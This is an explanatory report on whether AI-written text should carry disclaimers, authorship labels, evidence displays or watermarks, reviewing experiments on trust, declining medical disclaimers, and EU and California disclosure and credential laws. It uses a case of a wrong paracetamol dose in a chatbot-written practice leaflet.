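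However, all the information about sunscreen was correct, so it would have been a bad outcome if the disclaimer had lowered belief in it. The experiment shows that a disclaimer can have little effect on trust, but not whether the disclaimer would have helped people notice a mistake.

In a second experiment, 1,059 people saw the same information attributed to either the chatbot or a "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". They rated the professor's trustworthiness at 5.64 on a 7-point scale and the chatbot's at 5.11, and they found the information more credible when it came from the professor. A title therefore affected belief more clearly than the disclaimer had. People also found both sources more objective when the messages appeared gradually, with typing indicators, than when all the text appeared at once.

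Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested warnings on false or misleading content. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, most participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then rated how much they agreed with statements about the theory. Reading the article increased agreement with the theory, whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author.

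ChatGPT's own disclaimer, placed after the article, had no effect. Other participants read a longer passage before the article, explaining how AI systems pick up biases and invent facts. This lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on them.

In the second experiment, where the article included invented professors and statistics, a correction did reduce its influence. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised criticisms of the theory. Among people who read both the earlier passage and the correction, the article no longer had a detectable effect. The correction alone wasn't significantly better than the passage alone, so the evidence is strongest for using both. Spearing and colleagues didn't test an accurate article on the same subject, so their experiments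 don't show whether any of these measures would also have reduced belief in good arguments.

### Why the results differ

The disclaimer seems to have helped when people could find the mistakes themselves. Most people have some idea whether neon green is a plausible colour for a familiar object, and a warning may prompt them to use that knowledge, but few know whether a particular professor of economics exists. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants didn't know the answers either, but they had links and a search engine, and the hedges encouraged some of them to look the answers up. Liao and Sundar's results fit this pattern: their warning icon had no effect, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer.

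The experiments also differed in how often people saw the warning. Nahar and colleagues put it next to every answer, while participants in the sunscreen experiment read it once, before the conversation. Repetition may help people remember a warning during a short experiment, but they may stop noticing it over months of daily use.

Some people may also see a disclaimer as a reason to trust an AI. Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people for *The Transparency Trap* and reports that some saw AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty or self-awareness. The survey was too small to show how common this is.

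Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard ChatGPT warning did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. A warning that a chatbot often gets doses wrong for rarely prescribed drugs should therefore be more useful than one that says it can make mistakes.

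Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most experiments measure only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted it or tried to check it. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it or tried to check the answer and missed the error.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Models used to add medical disclaimers to some answers, but by 2025 they had almost stopped. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The researchers counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer was no substitute for medical advice.

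| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rates behind the averages vary widely between companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, still gave a disclaimer in 57% of its answers, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, from 2025, gave none. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a statement that the model isn't a doctor. They also queried the models through developer interfaces, so their count leaves out any notice a chatbot's website displays beside the conversation. They collected the answers in early 2025, before the release of today's models.

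The paper reports a similar fall for questions about medical images, to 1.05% in 2025. That average conflicts with the paper's other figures, in which one of the four models from that year included disclaimers with 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

Even the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included disclaimers in only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, the category that the paracetamol question falls under, compared with 81% of its answers about mental health. General disclaimers have little effect in experiments, so their disappearance has probably changed what people believe only slightly. It would matter more if models had also stopped giving specific warnings, such as "more than 4 grams can damage your liver", but the study did not measure those.

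### Labels that say who wrote it

An "AI-generated" label describes a text's origin, which need not affect whether the text is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested such labels in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false news headlines, some in their original wording and some that ChatGPT had written from the same articles. They used 6-point scales to rate each headline's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

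In the first experiment, the label lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.17 points on average. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, so the label did not help readers tell them apart. Ratings of headlines by human journalists fell by a similar amount when the researchers wrongly labelled them as AI-generated. A "False" label, which appeared only on false headlines, lowered their ratings by 0.56 points and did not significantly affect ratings of true headlines.

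ChatGPT's wording itself seems to have made headlines more believable. Without labels, people rated its headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, although both versions reported the same stories. The "AI-generated" label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, which roughly cancelled this advantage.

The second experiment added explanations of the label. The label had no significant effect when people read that AI had only polished a journalist's text or written a first draft. When they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, ratings fell about as much as with an unexplained label. People therefore seem to assume that "AI-generated" means no human was involved. That assumption would be unfair to a doctor who used a chatbot only to tidy up a leaflet.

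This label on the father's leaflet would have corrected his mistake about who wrote it, and could have led him to look for a real leaflet. But it wouldn't have shown him that the dose was wrong, and a chatbot's correct leaflet would have had the same label.

### Showing the evidence

Another approach is to show readers how well sources support a text. Zhang and colleagues tested a sidebar that names a text's sources and shows how many of its claims have been verified, such as "5/5". Each of their 81 participants read three short scholarly texts, on the history of silk, the chemistry of matcha tea and quantum computing. One text had the sidebar, one had a "Made with AI" banner and one had neither. Some texts were true, while others contained fluently written fabrications, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China or a molecule called "Theanine-B". Participants rated each text from 0 (completely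 fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

| | Invented text | True text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Display of verified support | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a signal, people rated the invented texts slightly higher than the true ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. With the display, they rated the true texts more than 4 points higher.

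Zhang and colleagues conclude that people judged the texts without a signal by their fluency, and some participants did say they went by how well a text was written. But the topics make the ratings hard to compare. Among the texts without a signal, the true one was always about quantum computing and the invented ones were always about silk or matcha. People may have found quantum computing less believable. This could also explain part of the gap for the "Made with AI" banner, where the invented text was always about quantum computing.

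The display's large effect is more convincing, but the display was always correct by design. The researchers knew which texts they had made up and gave those the lowest score and the true texts the highest. Participants could do well by following the scores without considering the text. The experiment shows that people will believe such a display, and presumably they would also believe one that was wrong.

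A real product would have to work out the score automatically. Zhang and colleagues built a version that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for each one. It gives each source a weight, based on the website's reputation and how well the search result matches the claim. The system also generates five answers to the same question and measures the share of pairs that contradict each other. It then calculates

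support = Σ over claims (total weight of the claim's sources)^1.2

score = (1 − share of contradictory pairs) × tanh(support / 5).

The function tanh turns any amount of support into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer makes three claims, and each claim has two reputable sources that match it perfectly and have a weight of 1 each. Support is 3 × 2^1.2, or about 6.9, and the score is 0.88 if the five answers agree. If 3 of the 10 pairs of answers contradict each other, the score falls to 0.62.

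A claim without any sources doesn't change the support. A leaflet with one invented dose among many well-supported statements could therefore score as highly as one without the invented dose, provided the model gave consistent answers.

Zhang and colleagues applied the automatic score to 200 answers by GPT-4o mini, 41 of which another model had judged to be hallucinations. The score separated these from the other answers barely better than chance, with a discrimination of 0.535, where guessing would give 0.5. The web evidence alone scored 0.470, and the consistency check alone scored 0.601.

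Most of the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, and a false belief that many websites repeat can look well supported. A stronger model that read the sources closely might do much better. Until a system does, a "verified" sidebar could do more harm than no sidebar, since people in Ding and colleagues' experiment trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

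### Labelling an imitation

None of these experiments tests a signal that a text imitates a genre. They test signals about whether an answer might be wrong, whether AI wrote it or whether sources support it. A label such as "This is a practice leaflet for pharmacy students" lets readers know that no manufacturer endorses the leaflet and that its statements may not be meant as advice, even if they are all true.

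Researchers could test this by showing people a leaflet that gives either the correct dose or a wrong one and carries a genre label, an "AI-generated" label, a general disclaimer or none of these. They would need to ask readers how likely the dose is to be right, who they think approved the leaflet and whether they think the chatbot believes what it wrote. A genre label might correct readers' answers to the last two questions without helping them tell a correct dose from a wrong one. It could also make them doubt a correct dose, if they assume that everything in an imitation is made up.

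## Should a model say when it is only imitating a genre?

There are no experiments on genre labels, so the debate over them rests mainly on argument. Supporters of labels point out that readers can't tell when expertise is missing, and that someone who receives a copied text may not know it was requested as an imitation. The father who got his paracetamol dose from the family group chat faced both problems.

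A stricter policy would require companies to have their models state uncertainty. Companies have a reason not to do this voluntarily, since people were less willing to use a system that hedged in the first person. But the requirement wouldn't have helped the father, because the chatbot put the wrong dose in his leaflet at the lecturer's request, not out of uncertainty. A model can also give the correct dose with high confidence in a leaflet that no manufacturer has approved.

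### Who bears the cost of a notice?

Opponents reply that people who ask for an imitation already know that it is one. A novelist who needs a hospital letter for a story would have to delete the notice from every draft, and so would a pharmacist drafting a real leaflet.

People also stop reading notices they see too often. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which explain the EU's disclosure rules, advise companies to design notices that avoid this "banner blindness". If a chatbot puts a warning above every limerick, users may skip a warning above a table of drug doses.

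A notice can also make readers doubt accurate text. The "AI-generated" label on news headlines lowered belief in true and false ones by about the same amount. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage significantly less with media once they know AI made it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). People may engage less without believing less, but a clinic wouldn't want patients to stop reading a correct leaflet.

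A notice that a model is "only imitating" a genre suggests that the content is invented. But a model that writes an accurate medicine leaflet is both imitating a genre and giving correct information. A more useful notice would state what is missing, for example "No pharmacist has checked this leaflet."

These objections mostly concern the person who made the request, but much of a disclaimer's benefit goes to strangers. Suppose 10,000 people ask for practice leaflets containing a dangerously wrong dose, and one leaflet in 1,000 reaches somebody who takes it for real. If a disclaimer on the leaflet stops half of those readers, it prevents five people from relying on the wrong dose. If each of the 10,000 users spends five seconds deleting or reading past the disclaimer, that adds up to about 14 hours. This seems worthwhile for paracetamol leaflets but not for limericks, which hardly anyone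 would act on.

### Should a model show its reasoning?

A model could also show how it reached its answer. Before answering, many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and some chatbots show users these steps or a summary. Lack and colleagues think asking models to give users such reasons "should be actively discouraged".

A model's written reasoning steps imitate a person thinking aloud, which is also a genre, with phrases such as "First, I identify the relevant variables". The steps may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The user may see only a smaller model's summary of them, or a status word such as "analysing".

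Lack and colleagues warn that readers may take apparent reasoning as a sign of superior knowledge and defer to it. In one study they cite, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't".

People may assume that a system that does one task well can do related ones. Lack and colleagues give the example of a model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans but may do poorly on rarer diseases.

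They accept that writing out steps can make a model's answers more accurate and help developers moderate them. But they argue that users might still accept a wrong answer even when the model faithfully shows how it got there. They would rather base trust on tests of the system, much as doctors prescribe drugs that have done well in trials without knowing exactly how the drugs work.

Some of their evidence is less direct than they suggest. They cite the experiment by Ding and colleagues to show that random explanations raise trust, but it tested random citations. They also describe experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its bad advice. These results are a reason to be careful about what laypeople see, but a weaker reason to hide the reasoning from specialists.

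An article by the law firm DLA Piper (2026) defends visible reasoning by comparing the EU rules to a teacher who asks pupils to show their work. Teachers ask for this partly because the work reveals whether a pupil understood the problem or guessed. That reason doesn't apply to a model whose written steps may not match its computation. But the work also gives readers an argument they can check, however its author arrived at it.

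Suppose a chatbot tells the father that he can take 8 grams a day and shows the calculation: two tablets of 1,000 mg, four times a day. If his tablets are labelled 500 mg, he can see that the chatbot has used the wrong strength. The answer "8 grams" alone would give him nothing to compare with the label. But if the chatbot adds that "a healthy liver clears this amount easily", he gets a medical-sounding reason he can't check. Developers could therefore have chatbots show laypeople calculations and sources they can verify, and leave out the narration about reflecting and evaluating.

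### What if people already know?

Every kind of notice rests on the assumption that people who know the facts will behave differently. 4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 blog post, challenges that assumption with a story about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played a therapist. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had seen him working on it for months and understood that it was just software, but soon after she began typing to it, she wanted him out of the room. The post argues that teaching people how chatbots work (AI literacy) can't protect them when the problem is what they want.

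The post is about harmful attachment to chatbots, so it applies better to some readers than to others. Someone who confesses to a chatbot because they long for forgiveness may already know that it isn't a priest. The father lacks a fact that a line on the leaflet could supply, and he has no wish for 8 grams to be safe.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) presents a more hopeful view of teaching. It describes an online course, with an AI as co-instructor, that draws on inoculation theory. According to this theory, people resist misleading persuasion better after meeting a weakened form of it. Such a lesson might have students find the wrong dose in a polished leaflet. But a case study of one course can't show how well the students would resist a convincing text months later.

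Designers can also change the product instead of its users. Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026), in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, argue that the ease of talking to a chatbot is part of the ethical problem, because the resemblance to human conversation misleads people. An interface that breaks the illusion might reduce users' attachment to the chatbot, but it wouldn't help someone who sees only text copied from it.

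### Forms of signal

A signal can appear in the conversation, in the text itself or in the software around it.

| Signal | Whom it reaches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence before the text | The person who asked | Tells most of them what they know |
| A visible line in the document | Anyone who gets the whole document | Users must remove it from real drafts |
| An invisible watermark | People with access to a detector | No help to ordinary readers |
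| Plainer wording | Anyone who reads even part of the text | Weakens the imitation |
| No invented citations or credentials | Everyone, though they may not notice | Awkward for fiction and satire |
| A label in the interface | People using the chatbot | Easy to ignore, and the same for every answer |

A disclaimer placed before the text is the easiest to lose, since people usually copy only the part they asked for. A visible line in the text itself survives longer, but the student who photographed the lecturer's slide could have cropped it out along with the title unless it ran across the leaflet, close to the dose.

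Plainer wording is the hardest to remove because it runs through the whole text. It would ruin a parody, but it needn't harm a contract, since lawyers rated plain-English contracts just as enforceable as those in legalese. However, readers who judge a text by how easy it is to read may be more likely to believe a wrong dose in clear English than one in hospital shorthand.

A model can usually refuse to invent credentials and citations with little loss to the user. It can write "[name of prescriber]" or "[source needed]", which keeps the document's form and makes clear that the authority is missing. It can still make up a professor for a satirist if the name makes the joke obvious.

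Watermarks survive copying for a different reason, which is that they are part of the wording itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally good words to choose from, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

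In a simplified text watermark, the model repeatedly chooses between two equally good words, and each choice in unmarked text has a one in two chance of matching the key. If a passage contains 20 such choices, the probability that all of them match by chance is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. With three choices, it is one in eight. Short texts are therefore hard to identify, and so are factual ones, which offer fewer choices because fewer words would be correct.

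A photograph of the lecturer's slide would preserve the watermark, because the watermark is in the words. But the leaflet was short and mostly exact instructions, so the signal might have been too weak to detect. Detection is also available only to eligible organisations, such as regulators and fact-checkers, and to some businesses, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Even with a clear result, the father would have learned only that Claude had probably processed the text, which could be equally true of a correct leaflet.

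### Credentials and disclosure in law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies the state's rules on claiming protected health care titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the law at the time explicitly covered only individuals and corporations who misrepresented themselves as medical providers.

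The new law bars an AI system's advertising and "functionality" from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing its care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, so a chatbot that opened 1,000 conversations with "As your doctor" could commit 1,000 violations. Licensing boards can seek a court order to stop the violations. The Medical Board of California (2026) tells consumers to file a complaint if an AI system impersonates a health care provider.

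The law is about claiming credentials, and writing in a clinical style doesn't necessarily do that. Anybody can learn shorthand such as "Paracetamol 1 g PO QDS", but signing as "Dr A. Lee, MD" is a claim to a qualification. "Patient examined, liver normal" includes no title, but it describes an examination that never took place. A model can write like a doctor without using a false title or inventing an examination. The wording of the law doesn't settle whether a whole page of clinical shorthand implies a licensed author even without a name.

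Other rules concern what a system does, whatever it calls itself, so a chatbot could break one even when writing in plain English. In September 2026, California's governor signed another bill on AI in health care, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979*. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described the bill in August as barring AI from independently performing clinical functions that require a licence.

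Jurisdictions also differ in how far they restrict legal work itself, as well as legal titles. American states generally forbid people without a licence to practise law, which often includes advising a particular person on how the law applies to them. In England and Wales, anyone may give general legal advice, but pretending to be a solicitor is a crime. Removing "As a lawyer" from a chatbot's answer would therefore more clearly avoid the English offence than an American ban. It is less certain how far either set of rules covers a company whose chatbot drafts contracts.

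The European Union's AI Act regulates disclosure of AI use. Its transparency duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the ones that matter here:

- Providers must make sure people know that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
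- Organisations must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but they explain how it reads the law. One prominent notice at the start of a conversation will usually be enough, though reminders are likely to be necessary where people are more likely to be misled, as with health advice and legal assistance. Providers must also make sure that a system says it is an AI when someone asks.

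A clinic that publishes an AI-written paracetamol leaflet on its website would need to label it as AI-written, unless a person with relevant knowledge had checked the facts, not just the spelling, and the clinic took editorial responsibility. The exception makes sense because readers can then hold the clinic responsible for the leaflet, even though an AI drafted it.

The labelling duty probably wouldn't have reached the father. The guidelines don't treat text for a small, closed group as published, which seems to exempt the lecturer's slide, and the Act doesn't apply to people using AI for personal purposes, such as a family chat. None of these duties requires a company to disclose that a text imitates a genre.

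### Four cases

Suppose a user asks for a sonnet in biblical English for a friend's wedding. Both sides can agree that the model should just write it. The user knows what they asked for, and a guest who thinks the poem is ancient won't be harmed. The EU guidelines exempt even AI-generated fantasy novels from labelling. A watermark may not work either, since Uuk's newsletter reports that watermarking can affect quality in texts under about 150 words, and most sonnets are shorter than that. The model should be more careful if the user wants a chapter and verse number underneath, because this would turn an imitation of scripture's style into a false claim about the words' source.

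The disagreement is sharper over a mock contract for a law class. The lecturer who requests it doesn't need a warning, but a student might later reuse it for a real tenancy. A heading such as "Teaching example, not for signature" would warn that student, but it would spoil the document for a film crew that needs a realistic prop. A sensible default is for the model to include the heading and remove it on request. This won't satisfy people who think users should never have to undo a precaution meant for strangers, or people who think the precaution should be compulsory.

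If a user intends to sign a contract that a model drafts, the model shouldn't call it an imitation. A signed contract can bind both parties whoever drafted it, and a user who thinks of it as pretend may take it less seriously. The model should tell the user which clauses depend on local law, what it has assumed about their situation and which parts a lawyer should check. It should say this in the conversation, because a general warning inside the contract could confuse the other party without identifying any bad clauses. Where the model lacks a fact, such as the agreed notice period, it should leave a blank for the user to fill in before signing.

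Suppose a Muslim with diabetes asks a chatbot for a fatwa on whether they must fast during Ramadan. They may want to know what scholars have said, which a chatbot can report, or a ruling to follow, which requires a qualified jurist. The case for signalling is strong here even if the answer is accurate, because accuracy doesn't make the chatbot a mufti. California's law on health care titles wouldn't stop a company from calling its chatbot "Mufti". The EU rules would require the company to disclose that "Mufti" was an AI, but the user wouldn't know from this whether a scholar had approved the ruling.

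The story of Weizenbaum's secretary suggests that a believer might treat a chatbot's answer as a ruling even when they know it is a chatbot, so a notice at the top may do little. The model can instead put the source into each sentence, writing "Scholars generally exempt a sick person whom fasting would harm" in place of "You are exempt." It can name the schools and texts it relies on, and suggest asking a mufti for a ruling and a doctor whether fasting would be harmful. The answer won't read like a fatwa, but the chatbot couldn't have issued a real one. If the believer forwards a single sentence to a cousin who also has diabetes, the cousin will still see that it reports what scholars hold, and that the exemption depends on whether fasting would harm them.
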